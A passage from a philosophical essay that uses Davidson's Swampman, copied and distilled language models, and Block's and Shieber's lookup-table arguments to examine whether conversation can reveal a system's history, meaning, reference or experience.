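The closest real case to Swampman is a copied weights file. Developers routinely copy a trained model's weights to other computers. If both run on the same software, nobody can tell the copy from the original by talking to them, yet nobody has trained the copy itself. The person copying the file also doesn't need to know how the model works. Davidson thought Turing should have worried about a similar case, in which somebody reproduces the circuitry of a person's nervous system in a computer by a method that requires no insight into how it produces thoughts.

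The copy and the original may run on different chips, so whether they share a mechanism depends on how detailed the description is. But they carry out the same calculations on the same numbers. This makes the copy more like Swampman than like another of Block's machines, which imitates a person by computing the path of every particle in that person's body. Block doubts that this machine is intelligent, because it works by calculating trajectories.

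But a copied file has its weights because training gave them to the original, so that training is part of the copy's causal history too. A real Swampman would be a file that some random process had filled and that happened to match the trained one. For a model of PaLM 2's size, with 340 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, all 5.44 trillion bits would have to match. The chance of that is one in 2 to the power of 5.44 trillion, a number with about 1.6 trillion digits. Many other settings of the weights would presumably work about as well, so the chance of getting some competent network is higher, but surely still negligible.

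An examiner of real models can therefore set aside pure accident as an explanation, much as Davidson did with the object at the end of the line. Competent answers are good evidence that learning or design took place somewhere, but poor evidence that it took place in the system being examined, because copying is easy.

The copy also differs from Swampman in that its weights ordinarily stay fixed, while his brain starts changing as soon as he leaves the swamp and begins to acquire a history.

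A distilled model, like the octopus, learns to answer as another speaker would from a record of that speaker's answers. However, its connection to the world is less direct. If people who had been cold in January wrote the text that its teacher learned from, its remarks about winter trace back to those people through two rounds of training. It may also get more information from each example than the octopus did, because a developer with full access to the teacher can train the new model on the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token. For the octopus to get comparable information, each telegram would have to come with a list of how likely B had been to send each alternative.

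Distillation can resemble a trick that Block describes, in which a man called Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by passing each one's moves to the other. Block argues that the more a performance echoes someone else's, the less it shows about the performer's intelligence. A program that forwards each question to a second model and returns the reply works as Jones does, and it fails if someone disconnects the second model. A distilled model keeps working without its teacher, as the look-up machine does without its programmers. Unlike that machine, it does not normally store a table of replies, and it can answer questions that nobody put to the teacher. Its transcripts are usually similar to the teacher's but not identical.

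Compiled networks involve no learning. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Tracr, a program that writes a transformer's weights. A person writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do, and Tracr translates it into weights. These networks perform small tasks such as sorting a list, counting how often each token occurs or checking that brackets match. Lindner and colleagues wanted networks with mechanisms known in advance to test methods for working out what a network does.

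A compiled network resembles the look-up machine in that people supplied everything it can do. But a compiled sorter follows a procedure instead of retrieving a stored answer for each list. It isn't much like Swampman either, because people designed it deliberately and its weights look quite unlike those of a trained sorter. No compiled network comes close to holding a conversation. But even on a task as small as sorting, a tester can't always tell from the answers which network was trained. A list has only one correct ordering, so a trained network and a compiled one that both sort perfectly will give identical answers.

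Later work on another compiler, ALTA, complicates this a little. Peter Shaw and colleagues presented ALTA in 2024 and used it to show that a transformer can represent a method for computing parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones, at any string length. They also studied methods that a network could represent but that ordinary training on examples did not produce. If a small transformer answered parity questions correctly at every length an examiner tried, the examiner would have some reason to suspect that its weights did not come from ordinary training. That suspicion would rest on experiments about what training tends to produce, as well as on the answers.

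Also in 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench, a set of networks that fall between trained and compiled ones. They wanted realistic networks with a known internal structure, but Tracr's weights are unrealistic, so they trained networks to do the same tasks while forcing the internal computation to follow a structure chosen beforehand. This is very close to the rigged education that Turing called cheating, though they did it openly.

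## Why the origin of a competence might matter

Someone who only needs lists sorted has no reason to care whether the sorting network was trained or compiled. A system's history matters more to someone who wants to know whether it understands the word "dog" or can feel pain. Several philosophers hold that the answers depend partly on that history. If they are right, a conversation that does not establish the system's history cannot settle these questions, however well the system talks.

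### Davidson's argument against the Turing test

Swampman has never dealt with the people and things he seems to talk about, which is why Davidson denies that he means anything. The same requirement lies behind Davidson's objection to Turing, which runs as follows:

1. A conversation shows that a machine thinks only if it shows that the machine means something by its words.
2. To mean something by its words, a machine needs a history of dealings with the things they are about, and with other speakers who respond to the same things.
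3. The Turing test shows the judge neither the machine's present dealings with things nor its past ones.
4. Therefore, passing the test does not show that the machine thinks.

The first premise comes from the conditions of the test. We can usually tell that someone thinks, without finding out what they think, by seeing that they are a person. The test hides this evidence, so the interrogator has to detect particular thoughts in the replies, and can tell that the machine means something only by working out what it means.

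The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Davidson points out that nobody born long after the American Civil War can remember it, no matter how much they have heard about it. He also imagines a computer with sensors, programmed to answer "That's a dog" when someone asks and a dog is in range. Somebody's knowledge of dogs went into the program, but Davidson thinks this may not give the computer any knowledge of its own. He admits that it is unclear exactly what kind of history each kind of thought requires.

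In a companion essay, "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson writes that a thought about squid must trace back causally to squid. A language model's use of the word "squid" does trace back to them, because some of the people who wrote its training text had seen squid. But Davidson also says that an artefact must itself have learned from causal interactions with the world, and it is doubtful whether reading about squid would count. One of his examples suggests that reading sometimes might. He says that you don't know a person you have never seen, talked to or corresponded with, which seems to allow that people can get to know each other by letter. A machine that exchanged letters with someone might then know that person, even if it knew nothing about squid.

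Block objected to behavioural tests because they ignore how a system produces its answers. Davidson objected instead that the Turing test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed". He accepted judging a machine from the outside, as we judge each other, and didn't think that opening it would supply what is missing. A program specifies how to turn some symbols into others, but not what the symbols stand for. Even a builder who copied a person molecule by molecule could know everything about the copy's physics and biology without knowing what it was thinking.

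Davidson would instead let the interrogator watch the machine respond to things they can both observe. Since a program could produce the right responses to dogs, the interrogator may have to keep watching until the machine has acquired some history. This would show whether the machine had dealings with dogs only after the watching began. A robot that spends a year among dogs acquires a history with them, whether it learned the word "dog" during that year or arrived with it in its program. Davidson's remedy could therefore show that the robot now means something by "dog" without showing how it first became able to use the word.

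### Millikan on copying and selection

In *On Swampkinds*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan agrees with Davidson that Swampman doesn't think. Davidson's concern was Swampman's lack of a personal past, but Millikan focuses more on his lack of ancestors. On her account, an organ gets its function from a history in which organisms passed on copies of their genes and natural selection weeded out the versions that worked badly, so something that focuses light for no purpose is not an eye. Swampman's brain has no such history, so nothing determines whether it is working properly. Millikan remarks that if it made good cannibal soup, that would be as much its function as thinking. She argues that if there is no correct way for him to use his brain, his thoughts can be neither true nor false, and she concludes that he "thinks not at all".

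Millikan uses the idea of a real kind to argue that this is more than a dispute about the word "think". The members of a real kind are alike for a reason, so we can learn about the rest by studying a few. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs inherit copied genes and selection keeps them similar. Humans, including Davidson, form a real kind for the same reason. Davidson and Swampman belong to another kind, because they share an exact physical structure. But apart from each matching a particular human, swamp people would have nothing in common that set them apart from other physical objects, so Millikan thinks that no single science could cover both them and us.

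Millikan has a separate argument about what Swampman's thoughts could refer to. A philosopher who considers history unnecessary might say that some of them are about Davidson's wife because Swampman is disposed to respond to her. But he would also respond to her sister Elise if he mistook one for the other, or to a convincing lookalike. To exclude these women, the philosopher has to say that only responses under normal conditions count. Davidson learned to recognise his wife under particular conditions, and that history can help to determine which conditions are normal for him. Swampman never learned to recognise anyone, so he has no such history. Millikan concludes that only history can fix reference, but she admits that she is partly shifting the burden of proof, since she rejects the alternatives she can think of and challenges her opponents to find a better one.

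Millikan's view has different implications for a copied language model. Developers usually copy a weights file because the original works well, so the copies are alike for a good reason, as Millikan says 1969 Plymouth Valiants are, and someone who studies one copy can learn about the others. Training may also count as selection. Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, lists Millikan among several philosophers who include learning in the history that gives a state its content. If they are right, a copy inherits whatever functions the original's weights acquired, and an examiner who cannot tell the copy from the original has missed nothing that affects what either model's words mean.

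It is less clear what those functions are. Pretraining favours changes to a network that help it predict the next token. A part of the network that responds to the word "coconut" might therefore have the function of predicting nearby words rather than representing coconuts, unless representing coconuts is how it predicts them.

A distilled model raises a further difficulty because its weights are not copies of its teacher's. Its training favoured weights that reproduced the teacher's answers, so their function may be to match the teacher, whether the teacher is right or wrong. But Millikan accepts that a person can become able to think about something by dealing with other people who have dealt with it. A distilled model gets its words from such people through another model. Whether this is close enough to the case Millikan accepts depends on whether a model can pass on what people know about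 coconuts or only their words.

### Thinking without the right history

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that some thoughts need a causal link to their objects, but denies that thinking in general does. He imagines Robo-John, who behaves exactly like an ordinary man called John but was formed by chance, perhaps in a sandstorm. Robo-John has no causal connection to Plato, so he cannot mean Plato when he says "Plato", but he could still be thinking. Someone who dreams of a unicorn is thinking, although there is no unicorn, and a brain in a vat could dream too.

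Kuczynski believes that a mind could have many concepts without contact with the world. He holds that a leg is anything that plays a certain role for a creature, so a brain in a vat could understand what a leg is without ever having encountered one. He also finds it absurd that your contact with your surroundings would make you a better mathematician than your duplicate in a vat. If Davidson insisted that every thought needs such contact, Kuczynski would reply that intelligence must then be something other than a grasp of propositions, because Einstein's duplicate in a vat would plainly not be stupid.

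Davidson could object that beliefs come in large networks. In his example, a computer can tell us that a flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, but it doesn't know this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. If a machine's lack of history means it has no thoughts about Turin, it may be hard to maintain that it has other thoughts. Arithmetic is a better case for Kuczynski, because it doesn't obviously depend on thoughts about particular objects. If he is right about it, an examiner doesn't have to investigate a machine's past before asking whether it reasons about numbers. To find out whether the machine has thoughts about Socrates, the examiner would still need to know whether it has a suitable causal connection to him.

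Functionalists give history even less weight. They hold that a state is a belief or a pain because of the role it plays now: what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. Swampman's states play the same roles as Davidson's, so on this view he believes and feels much the same things. A functionalist can still deny that Block's look-up machine has beliefs, since its stored replies do not interact as beliefs do. Millikan describes one such position, on which reference depends on links between the head and the world, but psychology needs only "narrow content", which does not depend on them. Swampman would share all of Davidson's narrow content.

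Richmond defends a similar conclusion about cognitive science without first assuming that Swampman has representations. He agrees with Millikan that nobody can discover what representation is by simply declaring Swampman an example of it. He uses Swampman the way researchers use cardboard cut-outs to study how frogs and toads catch prey. If an animal attacks a moving piece of cardboard of about the right size, it evidently isn't relying on the other features of a real insect, and researchers can conclude this without treating the cardboard as an insect.

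In Richmond's thought experiment, Davidson goes to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman goes to another, and the scientists don't know which of the two they have. They study their subject's memory and ability to find his way around, using questionnaires, brain scans and computer models, and they explain what he does partly in terms of what his brain represents. Richmond finds no way in which the laboratory with Swampman would do worse. The explanations work just as well for Swampman, who has no history of selection, so Richmond infers that they never relied on one. If we should define representation by its role in such explanations, we should leave selection out of the definition.

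Richmond sets aside abilities that involve the past by definition, such as recognising one's own mother, and he accepts that history helps to explain how brains evolved. A defender of Millikan could still ask what justifies the scientists in saying that Swampman has made a mistake rather than just done something unusual. Richmond thinks they can describe patterns in Swampman's behaviour, or use a standard of success that doesn't involve selection. His thought experiment also matters for examiners, because the sameness that makes history unnecessary to the scientists' explanations also prevents them from discovering that history, even with a brain scan.

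### Testing a kind of machine over time

Schweizer (2012), in *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test*, argues that what a system's words refer to depends on its history, and proposes a test that takes this history into account. He imagines a robot that can do everything people normally do with words and objects. If its makers simply installed its English, then on its first day it would say "water" without ever having come across any, and Schweizer argues that the word would not refer to water. The word might refer to water after the robot had dealt with water for some time and talked about it with people. The robot could therefore behave equally well on both occasions but mean something by the word only on the later one.

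Schweizer also argues that reference depends on a community. Most people can talk about gold without being able to tell it from similar materials, because they rely on experts who can. He borrows Hilary Putnam's comparison of language to a steamship, which takes many people to operate, unlike a hammer. A robot that settled among English speakers might eventually become a member of their community, but it would still depend on a language that humans created. Schweizer therefore wants to test whether a group of such robots could develop a language and culture of their own, starting with only the surroundings that our ancestors had before they could speak. Humanity has already passed this test, and any Martians who had developed their own language would have passed it too.

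This test would use behaviour to learn about origins, because the examiners would know what the machines started with and could watch a language appear. But the result would apply to the kind of machine and not to each individual machine, which might be a copy of a robot that had done the learning. For today's language models, the test would have to start with untrained networks and no human writing, so a conversation with a trained model is very weak evidence about whether its kind would pass.

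### Whether a language model's words refer

Schweizer can talk about Madagascar, where he has never been, and Isaac Newton, who died long before Schweizer was born, because he belongs to a community that has kept their names in use. Saul Kripke's causal theory of reference explains how this works for proper names. Somebody gives a person or place a name, other people pick it up, and later speakers refer to the same person or place by continuing the chain, even if they never met the person or know little about the place. Since these chains can run through books, some philosophers think they can also run through a model's training text.

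Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are among those who suggest that a model might refer by deferring to other speakers, according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that models can inherit reference from their training data. They left open whether this requires particular intentions. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that it requires no intentions that models are incapable of having. He assumes that current models have no mental states, and claims only that names and many general terms in their output refer to things, not that the models intend to refer to anything.

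Koch compares a model with a random letter generator that happens to print "Kripke was a philosopher". He thinks the generator's output isn't even a sentence of English. If he is right about models, the same words from a model would be a true statement about Kripke. His defence of models therefore depends on their history just as much as Davidson's objection to Turing did. Someone who saw only the printed words could not tell whether their source had the right history. On Koch's account, even a distilled model might refer to Kripke, provided the second round of training also preserves reference.

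Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a word's past doesn't determine what it means on a particular occasion. They imagine that a woman called Sita mistakes an object stuck in a window for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to mean that. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, Sita's intention helps to determine what "bat" meant, even when her listeners have good reason to interpret it differently. They argue that a model has no such intentions, so nothing determines what its words mean.

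They do allow for borrowed meaning. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats this without knowing which sort of bat it is, the first speaker's intention determines what she has reported. They think such cases are rare among people, but a defender of models could argue that most of what a model writes is like this. The defender would then have to explain whose use the model is borrowing, because its training text contains "bat" in both senses, from many speakers. The surrounding words often make one sense far more natural, but Sita's mistake was meant to show that the natural interpretation can be wrong. The objection has less force against Koch's claim about names, at least when a name has only one well-known bearer.

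Others have looked for meaning elsewhere. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. Koch later defends the causal theory against Green's alternative, which is inspired by J. L. Austin. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but holds that its outputs can still be true or false. Its subtitle mentions "design intention", which suggests that the relevant history is that of the model's builders. Baggio and Murphy answer Mandelkern and Linzen as internalists, who look for meaning in the speaker's mind, and if they are right, a chain of earlier uses is the wrong thing to look for. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) treats text-only models as lacking reference, but considers whether they might have another kind of meaning.

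Even a complete record of a word's past uses might not determine its meaning. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), inherited use can explain how a model's words are connected to earlier human uses, but not fully what reference is. A puzzle Kripke found in Wittgenstein makes the problem more precise. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past uses of "plus" fit addition, but they also fit "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Their past sums therefore don't determine whether they ought to answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 plus 57.

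*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the puzzle to language models. It argues that past use can explain why a model does well on problems close to its training examples, but cannot justify assuming that a word keeps its meaning on problems far from them. Davidson and Millikan might reply that they require more than a list of past uses. But the puzzle shows that someone could know every sum in a model's training data and still not know which rule, if any, the model had learned.

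### Experience and moral status

Davidson thought that Swampman would lack feelings as well as thoughts. The philosopher Fred Dretske defended a similar conclusion about experience in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995). He argued that experiences are representations, and that our senses acquired the function of representing things such as colours and sounds through evolution. Swampman's eyes and brain have no evolutionary history, so on this view they lack that function, and he has no experience of colours or sounds. Dretske compared him with an accidental duplicate of a car. If the pointer on its dashboard didn't move when somebody added fuel, the pointer wouldn't be broken, because nobody had designed it to show the fuel level.

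Michael Tye also explains experience as a kind of representation, but in *Consciousness, Color, and Content* (2000) he held that Swampman would have experiences. He argued that a creature without an evolutionary past can still represent its surroundings if its inner states track them when it is doing well. David Chalmers reached the same conclusion from a more general claim, arguing in 1995 that any two systems with the same detailed organisation have the same kind of experience. In his best-known argument, he imagined replacing a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips that do the same work. The person would go on behaving normally and describing vivid colours. If their experience of colour were fading, a rational person would be badly wrong about their own experience, which Chalmers found very hard to believe.

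Chalmers's argument is about what a brain is made of, but we could adapt it to be about a brain's history by replacing the neurons with ones that had formed by chance, instead of with chips. After the last replacement, the person would have a brain made entirely of parts like Swampman's. Dretske could reply that a new part can take over the function of the part it replaces, as a new fuel gauge does in an ordinary car, but that Swampman's brain was never part of a system that already had functions. The adapted argument is therefore weaker against Dretske than the original is against someone who thinks that silicon cannot support experience.

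The dispute affects moral status, which a being has if its interests count for their own sake. If Swampman stepped on a thorn, he would shout and limp exactly as Davidson would. If Dretske is right, Swampman would feel nothing, and if moral status depends on being able to feel, we could not wrong him by injuring him. Many people will take this as a reason to reject Dretske's view. Richmond, citing the philosopher Louise Antony, observes that an oncologist would be just as interested in treating a patient from the swamp as one from Dallas. That observation is about medicine, but a doctor would also be unlikely to withhold painkillers because the patient had no ancestors.

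People who reject Dretske's view can still discount a language model's reports of pain because of how it learned to make them. They don't have to believe that a different past would by itself have made the pain real. Some moral claims also depend on history, whatever is true about experience. If Davidson had borrowed money from a friend, Swampman would seem to remember the loan and might offer to repay it, but he would never have borrowed the money.

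## What a conversation can rule out

If a friend asked Swampman about the loan, his answer wouldn't help the friend tell him from Davidson. In general, a conversation can't distinguish between two histories that lead to the same answers. Basic probability theory shows how far this limit extends.

### When two histories predict the same answers

Let H and K be two hypotheses about a system's history. An examiner asks *n* questions and keeps a transcript. The probability of that transcript on H is a product with two factors for each turn: the probability that the examiner asks that question, given the conversation so far, and the probability that a system with history H gives that answer. The examiner chooses the questions without knowing which hypothesis is true, so the first factor is the same on K and cancels when we divide. This leaves

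likelihood ratio = [P(a₁ | H) / P(a₁ | K)] × [P(a₂ | H) / P(a₂ | K)] × … × [P(aₙ | H) / P(aₙ | K)],

where P(a₁ | H) is the probability of the first answer on H, and each later probability also takes account of everything that came before.

If H and K give every possible answer the same probability at every turn, each factor is 1 and so is the product. The conversation therefore leaves the odds unchanged. Asking more questions or cleverer ones makes no difference, because the condition covers every question the examiner could have asked.

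A conversation therefore cannot change the odds that a man is Swampman rather than Davidson. If they are one to 10^30 beforehand, they are still one to 10^30 after a lifetime of talk. (The number is invented, and the real odds are probably far lower.) Someone who had watched lightning strike the tree and a man walk out of the swamp would have evidence that no conversation could provide.

Distillation is a harder case because it is common. Suppose an examiner knows something about a developer's habits and puts the probability that the developer distilled its model from a competitor's at 0.3, and the probability that it trained the model on human writing at 0.7. If the two histories would produce models that behave alike, the examiner should keep these probabilities however long the examination lasts, even after learning a great deal about what the model can do.

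An examiner can also learn to recognise a particular model from its answers without learning which history produced it. Each history could have produced many different models, and the probability of an answer given that history is an average over all of them. Suppose half the models that distillation might produce would name tea as their favourite drink, and so would half the models trained on human writing. Asking about favourite drinks would help to distinguish one model from another, but the likelihood ratio for the two histories would be 0.5/0.5, or 1, so the answer would not favour either history.

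### When the answers differ slightly

Different histories will often leave some difference in the answers. Suppose that a distilled model answers "yes" to a certain kind of question with probability 0.6, while a model trained on human writing does so with probability 0.5. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of distillation by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each "no" multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the model really is distilled, the average change in the natural logarithm of the odds is

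0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per question. The unit is the nat, which measures information with natural logarithms as the bit does with logarithms to base 2. A hundred independent questions yield about 2.01 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 7.5. An examiner who started at 0.3 would end up at about 0.76. A thousand questions would typically multiply the odds by more than 500 million.

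The factor is 7.5 only if exactly 60 of the hundred answers are "yes". With 70 it would be over 400, and with 50 about 0.13, which is strong evidence for the wrong history. The evidence favours the wrong history whenever 55 or fewer answers are "yes", which happens in about 18 per cent of such examinations. With a thousand questions, this kind of error is very unlikely.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. An examiner who asks one question in a hundred different wordings may get the same answer a hundred times, which could provide little more evidence than asking once. The examiner also has to know the two probabilities, 0.6 and 0.5. The obvious way to find them is to test many models whose histories are already known, so the conversation is informative only because somebody has kept records of how other models came about.

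Even then, the result compares only two histories. A copy of a distilled model's weights would also say "yes" with probability 0.6. A hundred answers might raise the odds of both distillation and copying by a factor of 7.5 against training on human writing, but they would not change the odds of distillation against copying. A conversation counts against a history only if some rival history makes the answers more likely.

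### Equal scores from different systems

Published comparisons of AI systems often rely on a single score as evidence. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which models with different histories reached similar scores. The paper's target is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than ten million human choices. Centaur predicts what people will choose in such experiments, and its makers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition.

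Da Pelo and colleagues object that Centaur was trained to match human choices, so a good match is unsurprising and does not show that it chooses as people do. They call the mistake of inferring human-like processes from human-level output the "ascription fallacy".

The researchers tested this with the two-step task, in which a participant picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its own planet with probability 0.7 and otherwise to the other one. On the planet, the participant picks one of two aliens, whose chances of giving treasure drift slowly over time. The researchers took five language models without Centaur's special training and gave them information about how rewards worked in the task. At each of the 300 human decisions in 150 trials, they sampled each model's choice 150 times and counted how often it matched the person's. The score was the average negative logarithm of the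 estimated probability of the human choice, so a lower score meant a better prediction.

The other models came close to Centaur's reported score, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Centaur's ability on this task came partly from training on a huge record of human choices, while the other models had their general training and some information about the task. Someone who knew only the scores could not tell which model had been trained on that record.

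The comparison with Centaur is rough, and Da Pelo and colleagues themselves call it descriptive and not strictly like for like. Centaur's score comes directly from the probabilities it gave to each choice, while the other models' scores are estimated from repeated answers. The researchers also set the models' "temperature" to zero, which normally makes a model give its most probable answer every time. The answers still varied a little between runs, but how often an answer appears under this setting can differ a lot from the probability the model gave it.

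Two models can also get the same score while giving different answers. Suppose a person makes two choices. One model gives the first choice a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.5, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.8. Both models get the same average score, but an examiner who repeatedly asked for their answers to the first problem could soon tell them apart. The likelihood argument requires equal probabilities for every transcript, a much stricter condition than equal benchmark scores. The result for Centaur therefore shows that a good score is weak evidence about how a model acquired an ability, but leaves open whether the full set of answers would reveal more.

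Da Pelo and colleagues recommend comparing errors and response times as well as accuracy. They also give half the weight in their overall measure to structure, meaning whether a system works the way theories of human cognition describe. On the two-step task, Centaur met only one of the structural requirements, which was to keep information available between the first choice and the reward. That requirement carries a sixth of the weight for structure. They established that Centaur met it from published descriptions of how Centaur works, because its choices alone would not have shown it.

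### Luck and the look-up machine

A short conversation can rule out some explanations of good answers because they are so improbable. The simplest is random typing. A keyboard with 26 letters and a space can produce 27^1000, or about 10^1431, different strings of 1,000 characters. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so perhaps 2^1000 of these strings, about 10^301, would read as ordinary English. The chance that random typing produces any of them is about one in 10^1130. A single page of sensible replies therefore rules out random typing, but it doesn't rule out a competent system that formed by chance, as Swampman did.

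Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses an idea from computer science to explain how a sample of answers can establish a general ability. In an interactive proof, a verifier tests a prover's claim by asking questions that involve random choices. For example, the prover might claim that two large networks of points and lines have different structures, so that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. The prover can work out the answer if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing correctly *k* times in a row is one in 2^k, or about one in a million for twenty rounds.

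Shieber treats conversation in a similar way. He supposes that a system has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of inputs. If a judge tries *k* sequences drawn at random, a system without that capacity has a probability of less than e^(−k/16) of responding sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. This bound is about one in 500 for a hundred sequences and one in 10^27 for a thousand. (For 300 sequences Shieber prints one in 10^10, but his formula gives about one in 140 million.) Real judges do not choose their questions at random, but Shieber expects that a judge who adapts to earlier answers could need fewer sequences.

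This gives a judge good statistical evidence of competence, but Block's look-up machine is also competent until its table runs out, so Shieber needs a physical argument about storage to exclude it. A machine prepared only for the questions it actually received would need storage proportional to the length of the conversation. But the judge's sample shows that the machine can handle a large fraction of all possible conversations, and the storage needed for prepared replies to those grows exponentially with conversation length.

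Shieber then estimates how much the universe could store. He allows one bit for each cube with sides of 10^-35 metres, because current physics suggests that nothing smaller could store information. A cubic metre would then hold 10^105 bits, and the part of the universe that could have affected us is smaller than 10^79 cubic metres. That gives a limit of 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. Since 2^670 is more than 10^200, a conversation of about 670 characters, or 140 words, has more possible versions than the universe could store. A conversation of that length would take less than a minute at a normal speaking rate. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the necessary length would still be only about 800 words. Other physical arguments give much smaller limits, of 10^120 or even 10^90 bits.

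A table that left out gibberish would still be far too large, because 10^301 of the 10^1431 strings read as English. McDermott (2013) makes the restriction more precise in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He limits the judge to 500 characters at a time, mostly made up of the 10,000 most common words, with a small allowance for names and punctuation. This still leaves about 10^367 possible inputs at each turn. For fifty exchanges he gives a total of about 10^17,500 nodes, although his own figures multiply to 10^18,350. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a still larger figure for his estimate. A table of any of these sizes is physically impossible.

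Programmers could make the table smaller with tricks. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and asks for the name later, a pure table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. A program could instead store the name and insert it when needed. McDermott argues that a few tricks of this kind would make no serious difference to the size, and that anyone who shrank the table enough would have had to solve real problems about language and knowledge. The storage argument directly excludes only the exhaustive table, not every simple mechanism. His claim that no short list of tricks would be enough is unproven and rests on his judgement of how hard the problem is.

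*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains why a proof is hard to get. If people never exchange more than 10^20 bits before deciding whether somebody is conscious, a table of every possible exchange is finite, so a computer could in principle pass the test. Anyone who thinks that machines cannot pass therefore has to argue about the resources they would need. One could conjecture that every program that passes must grow exponentially with the length of the test, as the table does. But computer scientists have been unable to prove even much better-defined conjectures of this kind, and Aaronson sees little hope of proving this one. Language models have since made the conjecture look doubtful, at least for short tests. The weights of a model of PaLM 2's size take up about 5 × 10^12 bits, far less than 10^200.

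### Where a compact system could have come from

A judge who accepts the storage argument can conclude that the replies come from something much smaller than an exhaustive table. Aaronson reports that some critics of John Searle, who argued that a program could converse without understanding, infer more about the mechanism. They think a compact program would need to represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this argument very interesting but declines to say whether such a program would have a mind. In *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Fagan (2026) proposes a ratio that divides a system's successful output by the information it must store. As the permitted conversations grow longer, this ratio falls towards zero for a table but not for a compact program. Fagan calls it "operational consciousness",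 but it measures how efficiently a system uses storage and doesn't show that the system feels anything.

None of these arguments shows who or what made the compact system. The storage limit applies equally whether engineers designed the system, a training program adjusted its weights, or somebody copied it from another computer.

The system being tested may not be the one that has the competence. Shieber gives a six-line program that can pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, much as Block's chess player passes moves between grandmasters. Each judge has a sensible conversation, but all the intelligence belongs to the judges. The physical limits that rule out an impossibly large lookup table do not rule out a hidden person or a second computer supplying the replies.

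Complexity theory gives a reason to treat chance differently from learning. Aaronson discusses the creationist comparison of evolution to a tornado that assembles a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. A tornado could do this in principle, but the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. If there were a hundred parts, each with an even chance of landing in the right place, it would take about 2^100, or 10^30, tornadoes on average before all of them landed correctly at once. A process that kept each part in place once it landed correctly would usually need fewer than ten rounds. Training a network is more complicated, but it also builds on partial successes. This is why chance is a much worse explanation of competent conversation than evolution, training or a designer's trial and error.

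The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that a compact program that converses well might exist but take exponential effort to find. If that were true, a machine that conversed well would be very puzzling, because nobody could have had time to find its program. But developers have found networks that converse well for at least a few minutes, using a large but feasible amount of computing.

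Even the look-up table, if it could exist, might have been produced in any of several ways. McDermott describes how a computer could produce one from a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. The original program reads a question, updates its stored beliefs, replies, and repeats this for an hour. The computer replaces the reading step with a separate branch for each possible question. Within a branch the question is fixed, so the computer can work out the reply and the new beliefs in advance. It then does the same for every possible second question in every branch, and continues until the branches cover the full hour. The table doesn't need the stored beliefs, because it already contains every reply that depended on them. It also specifies when to type each character, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

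McDermott concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table. Many readers will find that harder to accept than Block's verdict on the machine. Whichever of them is right, the example adds a third possible history to the two Block described, in which programmers wrote the table or it arose by chance. Three tables with the same entries, one from each history, would give the same replies at the same speed, and a reader with access to every entry still could not tell which history each table had.

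McDermott would disqualify a table that a team of actors had written by imagining every conversation, because it would only pass on their thoughts after a delay. But he would accept an identical table that a computer had derived from a model of a mind. This rule concerns the table's history, so no judge could enforce it by asking questions. Turing's rule that only digital computers may play is similar.

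The judge has one advantage over someone who reads the transcript later. Shieber points out that interactive proofs usually convince only the person who asks the questions. A judge who has just made up a question knows that nobody prepared an answer to that exact question, and so can rule out one small part of the system's possible history. A later reader cannot be sure of this, because the judge may have kept to topics that the system's makers had rehearsed. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo", and its transcript can be identical to that of an honest examination.

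### The system's own account of its past

Asking a system how it learned does not help, even if it answers honestly, if its apparent memories do not come from the events they describe. Swampman would describe Davidson's childhood with apparent sincerity. Davidson would give the same description with the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is again 1.

McDermott points out that a machine built to pass as somebody's aunt would have a similar problem. It would need apparent memories of eating strawberries and cream or riding a snowmobile, or the judges would become suspicious. He assumes for simplicity that the machine takes itself to be Aunt Bertha. If somebody asked whether it was a program, it might reply, "My goodness! Won't my husband get a chuckle out of that idea!" On his assumption, the reply would not be a lie, because the machine has no stored belief that it is a program.

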